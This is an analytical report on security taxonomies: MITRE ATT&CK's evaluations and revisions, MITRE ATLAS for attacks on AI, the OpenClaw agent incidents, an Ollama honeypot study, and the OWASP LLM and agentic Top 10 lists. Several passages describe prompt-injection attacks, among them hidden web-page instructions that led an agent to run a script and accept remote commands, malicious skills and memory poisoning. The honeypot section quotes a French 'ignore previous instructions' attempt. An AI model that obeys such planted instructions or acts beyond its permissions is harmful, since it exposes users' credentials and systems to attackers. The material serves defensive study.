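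For 2024, MITRE tried to make the test more realistic by adding harmless activity to the network and recording how many alerts each product produced. Some vendors responded by setting their products to raise alerts for almost everything, which would overwhelm a real security team. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said in remarks MITRE reposted that some vendors had "higher false-positive rates than detection rates". The scoring was also flawed because missing one step could cause a product to fail a later one.

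Participation fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, saying it wanted to concentrate on its internal security programme and on new products. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September with similar statements about engineering resources and customers' needs.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reported other explanations. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part was expensive. He also conceded that MITRE, which tries to make each test harder than the last, may have gone too far, and that an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's goals had lapsed. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the tests "vendor theater", though his company still took part that year.

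SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reported that several of the 11 remaining vendors advertised 100% rates in at least one category. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research company Forrester, had warned a year earlier that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing selected results, using settings no customer would use, or treating a learning exercise as a contest.

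The average for 2025 was close to 100%, which Techzine took as a sign that the test was outdated, while Clancy thought it might have been too hard. Both could be right. In 2024 about two-thirds of the participants detected less than half of the attack steps, and Techzine notes that the weaker ones had since left. Vendors that expect to do badly drop out of a voluntary test, and those that stay know which attackers to prepare for, so the average rises even if products haven't improved.

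MITRE promised to revive the forum. In March 2026 its research group, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), advertised a new round with "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". A common score should make it harder for vendors to invent their own, although it is somewhat at odds with MITRE's refusal to rank. In May the Canadian security company Field Effect (2026) said it would take part in that year's evaluations. But in September CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos joined PIVOT, a rival programme run by the British testing company SE Labs (Poireault, 2026). CrowdStrike and Sophos had been among the 11 vendors in MITRE's 2025 round. No results from MITRE's 2026 enterprise round seem to have appeared by early December.

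### Revising the catalogue, and who pays for it

MITRE has kept revising ATT&CK. Version 18, released in October 2025, replaced each technique's old detection notes with a detection strategy, which outlines an approach, and analytics, which spell out what to look for on a particular platform. Lex Crumpton, who leads this work, admitted in Expert Insights' *MITRE Reveals "Detection Overhaul" In ATT&CK v18* that the old guidance "didn't always reflect how defenders, including us, work in practice". Virkud and colleagues found that vague or ineffective guidance was one reason for missing rules, so the change addresses a real weakness, though it can't help with attacks that leave no trace on the defender's machines.

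A bigger revision followed on 28 April 2026. Defense Evasion had long been the largest tactic, with 42 of the 191 techniques already in 2022. Version 19 split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explains. Stealth covers attackers who hide, for instance by giving malware the name of an ordinary program, while Defense Impairment covers those who break the defences, for instance by switching off the security software. The distinction is useful because the two call for different responses. Defenders have to search for a hidden intruder among normal activity, but they may notice disabled security software only because it stops reporting. Some techniques still belong to both tactics.

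Many people had to change their records when MITRE released ATT&CK v19, even though "no adversary changed their behavior on April 28," as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) puts it. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that Elastic relabelled the rules it supplies, but customers had to go through their own rules by hand and decide whether each one was about hiding from defences or breaking them. MITRE also retired the technique Impair Defenses and moved its contents to new numbers, so users had to check any rule, exception or chart that mentioned it. MITRE provided a crosswalk from the old entries to the new ones.

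Stealth kept TA0005, the identifier that had belonged to Defense Evasion. Old searches therefore still run, but their results now mix older alerts about all kinds of evasion with newer alerts about hiding only. A manager looking at a chart of TA0005 alerts for 2026 may see a drop in the spring and think that attacks have declined. CVE avoids this problem because it never reuses an old number for a different flaw.

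MITRE could make the change on its own authority, unlike the payment card industry with its CVSS threshold, and ATT&CK's users mostly had to edit their own rules. Virkud and colleagues thought insurers might start to base premiums on ATT&CK coverage. If they do, future changes might be harder.

ATT&CK has also begun to cover attackers' use of AI. MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems separately, in ATLAS, but attackers also use AI against ordinary networks. Version 19 of ATT&CK added a technique for using public AI services to research targets, and another, called Generate Content, that covers fake messages, recordings and other material whether a person or an AI model produces them. Tracking the behaviour rather than the tool is sensible because a defender who receives a convincing fake invoice often can't tell who or what wrote it. The same release added an espionage campaign in which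 attackers, probably directed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding agent to do most of the work.

Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added more techniques that MITRE describes as "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled", along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The boundary with ATLAS is already blurred. For example, the conventional entry on invisible text characters mentions that attackers can use them to hide prompt injections in e-mails, according to a change log from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

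AI may also make the catalogue less useful for judging how dangerous an attacker is. Analysts have tended to treat attackers who use many techniques as more dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) labelled a year of AI-enabled attacks that Anthropic had investigated and concluded that the results challenge this assumption. A likely reason is that AI lets people with little skill use techniques that once required training.

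### Outside advice and a better measure

On 25 February 2026 MITRE announced a 12-member Advisory Council for ATT&CK, which includes people from Google, JPMorgan Chase, a hospital company and CISA. The council advises on content, methods and long-term funding, but MITRE (2026) states that it has no governing authority, so ATT&CK still depends on one organisation, as CVE does. There's a case for keeping the council advisory, because two of its members work for Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which sell products that customers judge against ATT&CK.

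*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), published in September 2026, gives the most direct answer to the coverage problem. Security teams use charts that colour each technique green if they have a rule for it, but two organisations with the same green box can have very different abilities to detect that technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense proposes counting implementations, the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows with PowerShell, with a command-line program, or by editing the system's settings database directly. If a team's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, the team's coverage of that technique is 2/8.

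The new measure also rates each rule's robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it would be for an attacker to avoid the rule. A rule that looks for a particular file name has little robustness, because an attacker can rename the file. Precision is how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity. A free calculator works out all three figures from a team's rules, at least for rules in Sigma's format. The Center's first case studies used 144 Windows rules, and the one about the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in the finer measures.

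This is a clear improvement on counting labels, and it addresses an objection that Strom and colleagues raised years earlier: a single technique can cover many procedures. But nobody knows every way to carry out a technique. The Center built its list of implementations from ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team, using a language model to break the material down, so a team that scores 8/8 could still miss a ninth method. Vendors could start advertising these fractions too. A vendor that wanted 8/8 could write eight weak rules, and a buyer would notice only by also checking the robustness and precision scores.

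## MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems (ATLAS)

ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI. It sorts attackers' methods into tactics and techniques, lists mitigations, and includes case studies that break an attack into steps. It began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (ML is machine learning), which MITRE published with Microsoft and other organisations.

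The catalogue grew slowly at first. MITRE counted 30 techniques in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021) and 66 almost four years later. The catalogue then gained about 35 more in eight months, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a page by the training company CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | 57 |

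Most of that increase came quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* already reports 84 techniques as of November 2025. Much of the new material concerns AI agents.

### What ATLAS took from ATT&CK

In the July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics link to a tactic in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, whether through its files, an interface that programs can query, a product built on it, or the physical place where a system collects its data. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on, poisoning the target model or crafting a deceptive input. Attackers can do some of this on their own computers, where the victim cannot detect it.

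MITRE seems to have changed its mind about how much of ATT&CK to borrow. In 2021 it imported 14 tactics unchanged. The creation dates in the 2026 file suggest that it started over in January 2022 with ten of them, reworded for AI, and restored the other four later: Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. A likely reason for restoring them is that companies had begun connecting language models to tools and passwords, so attackers could steal those passwords and reach other systems. According to the Lateral Movement entry, agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

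Borrowing from ATT&CK meant that defenders who knew it could read the ATLAS chart straight away. MITRE could also adapt ATT&CK's software for ATLAS, including its chart viewer and a tool that helps organisations adopt new versions. MISP's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern* makes the ATLAS techniques available on a platform that organisations already use to share threat warnings.

ATLAS and ATT&CK share headings, but few of their individual techniques are explicitly linked. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026), a study of attacks on hospitals, examined 333 ATT&CK techniques and found that ATLAS had explicit cross-references for only 33. The researchers matched the rest by tactic and said these matches were their own inferences.

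ATLAS also hasn't kept up with ATT&CK's biggest recent change, the split of Defense Evasion in April 2026. The July data file still has the undivided tactic, with wording last edited in April 2025. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study of attacks recorded up to 20 September, also lists Defense Evasion as a single tactic. It lists AI Attack Adaptation where the July file has AI Attack Staging, so MITRE appears to have revised one of ATLAS's own tactics over the summer but left Defense Evasion unchanged.

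MITRE has no obligation to keep the two catalogues identical, but a few months' delay matters more than usual here because the ATLAS tactic links to TA0005, which now covers only Stealth. Anyone who follows the link finds nothing about breaking defences, though MITRE uses the ATLAS tactic for that as well as for stealth. In a report on the agent OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) filed under Defense Evasion a method that disables an agent's security features, which ATT&CK now calls Defense Impairment. The method fitted the tactic poorly even before the split, because ATLAS defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. No contract or regulation seems to be holding the old tactic in place, so this looks like ordinary delay rather than ossification.

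### Does a chart of network intrusions fit?

Several definitions in ATLAS still describe a break-in to a computer network. Exfiltration means stealing data "from your network", Persistence means keeping a foothold, and the example under Execution is a PowerShell script.

Suppose someone types one message into a shop's chatbot and gets it to reveal its confidential instructions. Using the chatbot falls under the tactic AI Model Access. The message is a prompt injection, which the OpenClaw report places under Execution, although the attacker runs no code. The reply falls under Exfiltration, which includes stealing information about the AI system. A defender can learn nearly everything about this attack from the label "prompt injection". Dividing it into three tactics adds little, because there are no separate stages at which to catch the attacker.

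Poisoning is harder to place among ATLAS's tactics. Suppose an attacker posts altered images on a public website, and months later a developer's program collects them as training data. The tactic AI Attack Staging includes poisoning the target model, while Persistence includes leaving poisoned training data behind. But this attacker never had a foothold to keep, and may not know which company collected the images. An investigator would want to know when the bad data entered the collection and which models were trained on it, and neither heading helps with that.

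The chart suits agents much better. An agent may have passwords, files and a network connection, so an attacker who controls it can do much of what an intruder on an employee's laptop can do. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a copy of an ATLAS case study, breaks one such attack into 18 steps and 17 techniques. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page, and the agent that read the page ran a malicious script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts, and the researchers could then send the agent new commands from a server. That sequence closely resembles a conventional intrusion. ATT&CK's structure probably fits AI systems better in 2026 than it did in 2020, mostly because AI systems have become more like the networks it was designed for.

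### Evidence from attackers and from researchers

An ATT&CK technique normally needs evidence that attackers have used it. The MITRE fact sheet for ATLAS sets a lower bar, accepting "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups as well as observed attacks. The lower bar makes sense because victims may not notice an attack on a model, may be unable to prove it, or may not publish it. A catalogue limited to confirmed attacks would probably have been of little use in 2021. People who design AI systems also want to know about a workable attack before attackers use it.

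The drawback is that a reader of the chart couldn't tell a laboratory result from a criminal's habit. In September 2025 MITRE gave each technique one of three maturity levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

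Users can filter the chart by level. A bank that wants something close to ATT&CK's standard can view only Realized techniques, while a researcher can include the rest. This is a sensible fix, and ATT&CK could use something similar for the few entries it includes based only on red-team research.

The levels rate the evidence for a technique, but they are easy to mistake for ratings of its danger or difficulty. In the July 2026 file, reading conference papers to learn about a target's AI is Feasible, while reading pre-print servers is Demonstrated, even though the second is no harder or more harmful. Presumably pre-prints appear in some documented case and conference papers appear in none. Acquiring publicly available models and datasets is Realized, although the download does no damage by itself.

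MITRE's OpenClaw report adds to the confusion by treating maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". By definition, one incident is enough to make a technique Realized, so a technique that one gang tried once in 2021 gets the same label as one that criminals use every day. The number of known incidents and the date of the latest would be a better guide to likelihood.

The case studies have the same problem. ATLAS marks some of them as exercises, but others tend to drop the label. CyberDefenders refers to "57 real case studies", and Vectra AI says the case studies document real-world attacks. Researchers may be making this mistake too. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) cites a study of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios drawn from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI.

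The number of case studies in ATLAS rose by 73% between September 2025 and May 2026, but this doesn't show that attacks on AI rose at a similar rate, because some of the new cases record demonstrations by researchers. Krawczyk and colleagues rank ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature and reliable of the sources they reviewed, but call the available sources incomplete overall.

### Fifteen days to a report on OpenClaw

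OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own devices and connect to their messaging apps and other services. It can complete tasks without anyone watching each step. MITRE first tested a new process for quickly investigating AI security incidents when OpenClaw was rapidly adopted in early 2026. MITRE published a report covering four cases on 9 February.

The first dates from 25 January, when a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services from a configuration file, and typed requests into the agent's chat window to gain full control of the software container it ran in. A day later, researchers showed they could hide a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users download from a shared registry. An agent that executed the skill could run any code the attacker chose on the user's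 system. The researchers also exploited flaws in an interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

On 1 February a researcher reported that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer within milliseconds. That flaw received a CVE number. The fourth case, from 3 February, was HiddenLayer's attack through a web page.

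MITRE published the report 15 days after the first case and six days after the last, whereas major releases of ATT&CK come about six months apart. This speed helps people coordinate when many are installing a new agent at once, because those who attack, repair and run it can use the same terms for attack methods while the problems are still new. The community that maintains OpenClaw also uses these terms in its draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which invites outsiders to report threats and propose fixes.

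The report also seems rushed. It describes seven new techniques as "unique to OpenClaw", but the next sentence says that all the techniques had been "demonstrated or realized elsewhere". A table of supposedly unique techniques lists at least five that MITRE had added the previous September, including AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory or conversation. For three techniques, the mitigation column says only "Still Under Investigation".

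A bigger problem is that the report bases its priorities on four cases that researchers found or staged within ten days. MITRE graphed the attack steps, looked for techniques that recurred, and recommended using the most frequent ones to set priorities. Its research centre announced the result in a post, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026). PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of the first case study under OpenClaw's earlier name, labels the case an exercise, as does the copy of HiddenLayer's case study. The most frequent techniques were therefore the ones that researchers chose to try. Criminals may well prefer the same methods, but the report has no observations of criminals to confirm this.

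### Monthly releases and the companies involved

Much of the recent work on ATLAS came through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which set up the Secure AI project in 2024 so that its member companies could strengthen ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The case studies make up over a third of the May 2026 total. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

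Monthly releases shorten the time that defenders face an attack with no entry, but they also give everyone who has copied the catalogue more changes to keep up with. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. Companies that refer to techniques by name in alert rules, test plans or contracts have to check for such changes up to twelve times a year.

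*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes reducing this work by generating assessment rules from the links between techniques and mitigations in a dated copy of ATLAS. When MITRE publishes a new version, the framework's developers can generate the rules again instead of editing each one by hand. Somebody still has to decide what would prove that a company has a mitigation in place, because ATLAS describes mitigations in general terms that fit any technology. For example, "Generative AI Guardrails", one of the mitigations in the OpenClaw report, could mean almost any filter on a model's inputs or outputs.

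Much of ATLAS's early material on AI agents came from a single company, Zenity, which sells security products for them. Zenity says it worked with MITRE to adapt 14 techniques and sub-techniques from its own open-source catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix. All 14 are among the 15 listed as new in MITRE's September 2025 release notes. They include stealing passwords from an agent's configuration file, finding out which tools an agent can use, and getting it to send data out through one of those tools, for instance by e-mail.

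Zenity also contributed to the first update of 2026. The update added AI Agent Clickbait, in which an attacker designs a web page to make an AI browser click a link or copy malicious code. It also added a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API so that its traffic looked like normal use of an AI service. This use of an AI service as cover makes the boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK harder to draw, now that ATT&CK has AI techniques of its own.

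Zenity has a commercial interest in how people use the list it helped write. In its article on the 2026 update, it tells security managers that alignment with frameworks is becoming a "procurement signal". It also suggests that they measure their maturity partly by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques they have mapped to monitoring controls. So a company can help write the entries, sell a product that covers them, and recommend that coverage as a reason to buy.

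None of this shows that the entries are wrong. Independent researchers used several of the methods against OpenClaw within months, and MITRE needs contributors who attack agents for a living. The more likely risk is uneven coverage, with more detail on attacks that vendors research and less on attacks that nobody sells a product to stop. The 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank may help to balance this, because they include five banks and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, which buy such products, as well as security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet.

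ATLAS already has coverage charts like those made for ATT&CK. Immersive Labs' *Visualize your AI threat defense coverage against MITRE ATLAS* advertises a chart that changes between red, amber and green as employees complete training exercises. The company says it gives "an instant picture of your defensive capabilities", but the chart records which exercises people have finished, so a square could turn green at a company that has no way to detect the attack. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". It suggests using ATLAS to discuss what could go wrong with a system, though a coloured chart can lead teams that share this vocabulary to treat risks as checkboxes again.

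### What attackers did to a decoy

Elzer and colleagues supplied some of the evidence that the OpenClaw report lacked. They built a honeypot, a fake server designed to attract attackers and record what they do. It imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. Ollama does not ask for a password by default.

The honeypot had two versions, neither of which used a language model. The simple version gave fixed replies, and the fuller one kept track of each visitor's session, solved basic sums and repeated words on request. The researchers ran one copy of each version with a cloud company in Frankfurt and another on a university network.

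Over 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four copies received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for the software version or details of the available models. More than 31,000 prompts were simple arithmetic questions such as seven times eight, probably to check that a working model would answer. Some of this traffic may have been harmless, since research services routinely scan the whole internet.

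Other visitors tried to use known flaws in Ollama to read password files and private keys, and hid cryptocurrency-mining code in the settings of new models. Some created models with the names of well-known ones, perhaps to deceive users. Elzer and colleagues also found "begware", instructions that would make a model ask its users to donate bitcoin.

Visitors also attacked through prompts. They tried to extract earlier conversations, confidential instructions and passwords. Some offered tools for reading and writing files to the supposed model. One told it in French to ignore its previous instructions and provide a link to a well-known prank video. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly toxic material, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

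Elzer and colleagues matched this behaviour to 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics. The other two, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, were largely or wholly impossible on an isolated decoy. The match is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers listed some behaviours under several tactics. Anyone could use the server without a password, so they put unauthenticated access and use of the interface under both Initial Access and AI Model Access. They put attempts to explore the server's files under Execution, Discovery and Collection, and prompt injection under Credential Access, Discovery and Collection. ATT&CK allows such overlaps too, but with labels this broad, a few behaviours can cover most of the tactics.

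They did not assign techniques, so nobody can use their results directly to move an entry from Demonstrated to Realized. It also isn't clear that such results should count, because the real attackers were targeting a fake AI system. The honeypot can show that people attempt prompt injection against exposed servers, but it had no model to respond, so it can't show how often those attempts would have succeeded.

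Attackers also steal files and mine cryptocurrency on conventional servers, so ATT&CK could describe much of that activity without ATLAS. The honeypot could capture few of the attacks that most need a separate catalogue, because it had no training process to poison and didn't read web pages or e-mails on anyone's behalf. Elzer and colleagues recorded no indirect prompt injection, the method HiddenLayer used against OpenClaw.

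## The OWASP lists for language models and agents

OWASP published its first Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in 2023. Like the web Top 10, the list ranks broad risks for people who build and buy applications, whereas ATLAS breaks an attack into the attacker's steps. Recent editions of the web list are four years apart, but OWASP has already replaced the LLM list twice, with the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026.

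### What survived three editions

Respan (2026), a company that sells testing for AI agents, traces the entries through the three editions. The numbers are ranks.

| 2026 edition | 2025 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 |
| 2 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 6 |
| 3 Excessive Agency | 6 | 8 |
| 4 Supply Chain | 3 | 5, as Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 5 Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 3, as Training Data Poisoning |
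| 6 Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 4, as Model Denial of Service, and 10, as Model Theft |
| 7 Misinformation | 9 | 9, as Overreliance |
| 8 Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | No entry |
| 9 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | No entry |
| 10 Improper Output Handling | 5 | 2, as Insecure Output Handling |
| No entry of its own | No entry of its own | 7, as Insecure Plugin Design |

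Excessive agency means an application gives the model more tools, permissions or independence than the job requires. Unbounded consumption means somebody can make the application do unlimited amounts of expensive computing. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the search systems that pick out documents for a model to read. Improper output handling means another program uses the model's output without checking it, such as when a browser runs a script the model wrote.

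Only three of the ten entry names in OWASP's 2023 list for language models remain unchanged. OWASP removed Insecure Plugin Design first. Plugins were one way to connect a model to outside tools. OWASP divided the entry's contents between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from. MITRE later renamed its own ATLAS entry on plugins.

OWASP renamed its System Prompt Leakage entry less than two years after adding it. The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives the model and the user doesn't see. By 2026 applications were also giving models tool descriptions, company policies and other hidden material, and an attacker could extract any of it. OWASP therefore widened the entry and called it Hidden Context Exposure. OWASP also tells developers not to treat hidden text as secret, so a leak matters mainly if the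 text contains something that should never have been there, such as a password, or helps an attacker plan the next step.

Model theft did not go out of date in the same way, since people can still steal models. OWASP merged it into Unbounded Consumption, which treats copying a model as one result of allowing unlimited queries. A cap on queries slows that kind of copying but can't stop an intruder from taking the model's file from a server, so the merged entry fits only one of the two kinds of theft.

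The category names that became outdated fastest referred to a particular piece of software, such as a plugin or a system prompt. "Excessive agency" means that an application is allowed to do more than it needs to, a definition that still applies when the software changes. Jeremy London of the security company Keeper told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began. The category has kept its name and become more useful since then.

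In 2026 OWASP added no new categories. It put instructions hidden in images or sound under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under Improper Output Handling. OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list. This keeps the list at ten, but the entries become broader and lose detail, as they did on the web list.

The category numbers change more than the names between editions. LLM06 meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Respan warns that if a finding was recorded as LLM06 in 2025, someone who looks it up in 2026 will find a different category. OWASP adds the year to each identifier, as in LLM06:2026, which prevents this confusion if people copy the full identifier.

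Users also update at different speeds. The training company SecureFlag has already changed its page to Hidden Context Exposure. In October 2026, *Guide to the OWASP LLM Top 10* (Simpson, 2026) still advertised coverage of model theft, almost two years after OWASP removed the entry. OWASP was also slow to update its own main page for the list, which on 12 August still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, nine days after the date on the new one, according to the Taiwanese tutorial *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026).

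### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

The first two editions depended entirely on practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when it began, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to affect the ranking.

The project's leaders collected 7,714 incidents. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) lists the sources as CVE, GitHub's security advisories, the open-source vulnerability database OSV, and AIAAIC, a database of harms involving AI. The leaders then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. The classifiers could sort 6,639 of the incidents, but the other 1,075, about 14%, contained too little detail.

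OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. It kept the vote dominant because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data could otherwise have overturned it. OWASP considers a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incidents differ sharply, but not enough to rewrite the list.

The published accounts give these weights but no formula, so this example is only an illustration with invented scores. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 100 for the vote and another for the incidents.

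| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined score (0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 80 | 60 | 75.0 |
| Misinformation | 25 | 90 | 41.25 |
| Another risk with few votes | 40 | 20 | 35.0 |

Prompt injection stays first despite its poor incident score. Misinformation overtakes a risk that had more votes, but it can't get near the top.

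The choice of formula matters as much as the weights. According to RockCyber, prompt injection ranked first in the vote and twelfth in the incident record, so the comparison must have included more than ten candidates. If OWASP had averaged the ranks with the same weights, prompt injection would have scored 3.75 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12), and a risk that came second on both measures would have beaten it with 2.0. Sensitive information disclosure seems to have been close to that, since it ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record. So OWASP probably combined scores or tiers instead of ranks, and a different but equally reasonable method might have changed the top of the list.

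OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with developing the edition, but according to RockCyber, the expert side of the comparison was a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. If those were the only votes, they carried three quarters of the weight in a ranking that companies around the world now use. By comparison, the web list's survey had 221 respondents, who chose only two of its ten risks.

RockCyber reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 between the two sides. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to moderately good. A much more precise estimate is unlikely with so few categories to compare.

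### Prompt injection: first in the vote, twelfth in the record

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for why so few incidents are recorded: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the public count understates a risk that careful companies are already working to hold off. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

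That is hard to reconcile with what OWASP's own people say about the defences. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London security conference in June 2026. Wilson told ReversingLabs that he had once considered it comparable to SQL injection, which careful programmers can largely avoid. He now thinks attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. The two positions are compatible if companies' defences mostly limit the damage instead of preventing injections, so that an injection succeeds but nothing happens that anyone would report.

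Rock Lambros led the 2026 edition with Wilson, according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026) in The Next Web. His blog, RockCyber, instead attributes the databases' undercount of prompt injection to their design. A CVE record describes a flaw in a particular version of a particular product. In a prompt injection, the model does what its makers built it to do, but with text it should not have trusted. Often there is no faulty version to name, no patch to issue, and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken.

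The categories also overlap, so one incident can fit several of them. Suppose a hidden instruction in an e-mail makes an assistant forward private messages to a stranger. The cause is prompt injection, the result is disclosure of sensitive information, and the assistant could send the messages only because it had excessive agency. If the public record describes only the leak, a classifier may reasonably file the case under disclosure. If this happened often, prompt injection would look rare even in a database that contained every case.

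OWASP could begin to distinguish between these explanations with data it already has. AIAAIC collects harms, so it can include cases that don't involve a faulty product version. If prompt injection is rare in CVE but common in AIAAIC, the vulnerability databases probably undercount it. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because news reports of a harm often don't establish its technical cause.

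A better test would be to collect a few hundred successful prompt injections from published research and companies' bug bounty programmes, then look for them in the four databases. If most were missing, that would support Lambros's explanation, but if most were present under other labels, the categories would be at fault.

OWASP's explanation implies that attempts succeed much less often at companies with strong defences than at those with weak ones, and that prompt injection made up a larger share of incidents before companies began defending against it. Testing this requires internal records of attempts and successes from both kinds of company. The Ollama honeypot can't supply them because it had no model for attackers to manipulate.

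Until someone does this work, we also can't rule out that practitioners overrate prompt injection. Lambros's explanation seems the strongest, because CVE's requirements are documented while the effect of the defences is a guess.

Misinformation had the widest gap, in the opposite direction. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record. OWASP is concerned that a model's false statement may now lead directly to an action. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it.

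OWASP concludes that practitioners underestimate misinformation. They may, but the choice of sources probably also contributed to the result. A database of AI harms probably contains many cases of chatbots giving people false information, so including one would raise the category's count. Misinformation also often involves no attacker. A security specialist who ranked it near the bottom may have thought it belonged on a different list, and counting incidents can't resolve that disagreement about scope.

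Lambros would spend money first where the vote and the incidents agree, mainly on sensitive information disclosure and on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. As a simple case of excessive agency, the testing company Citadelo describes a tool that summarises e-mail but also has permission to send it. Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize objected in ReversingLabs's article that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency could leave the system less secure. That might be true of a system whose job is to repair itself, but it's a poor reason to let an e-mail summariser send messages.

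### A second list, and then several more

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The LLM list covers a model that works as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that can call tools, keep memory between sessions, and affect other systems. OWASP separated them for a practical reason: the developer of a chatbot and the developer of an agent that changes a company's records have different problems, and a single list of ten would have left out more of each.

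The boundary between the two lists is hard to apply. A tool that summarises an inbox is a component. If the developer lets it remember earlier messages and send replies, it starts to look like an actor, although the model is the same and the same hidden instruction could mislead it. OWASP acknowledges that many real incidents fall on the boundary and recommends reading both lists. This is sensible advice for a designer, but someone counting incidents has to choose one entry or count the case twice.

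*OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026), an article from the network company A10, describes the two lists as covering the model layer and the execution layer. This description is easy to remember but doesn't quite match the lists, because the third entry on the LLM list, Excessive Agency, concerns the tools and permissions that a model can use to act.

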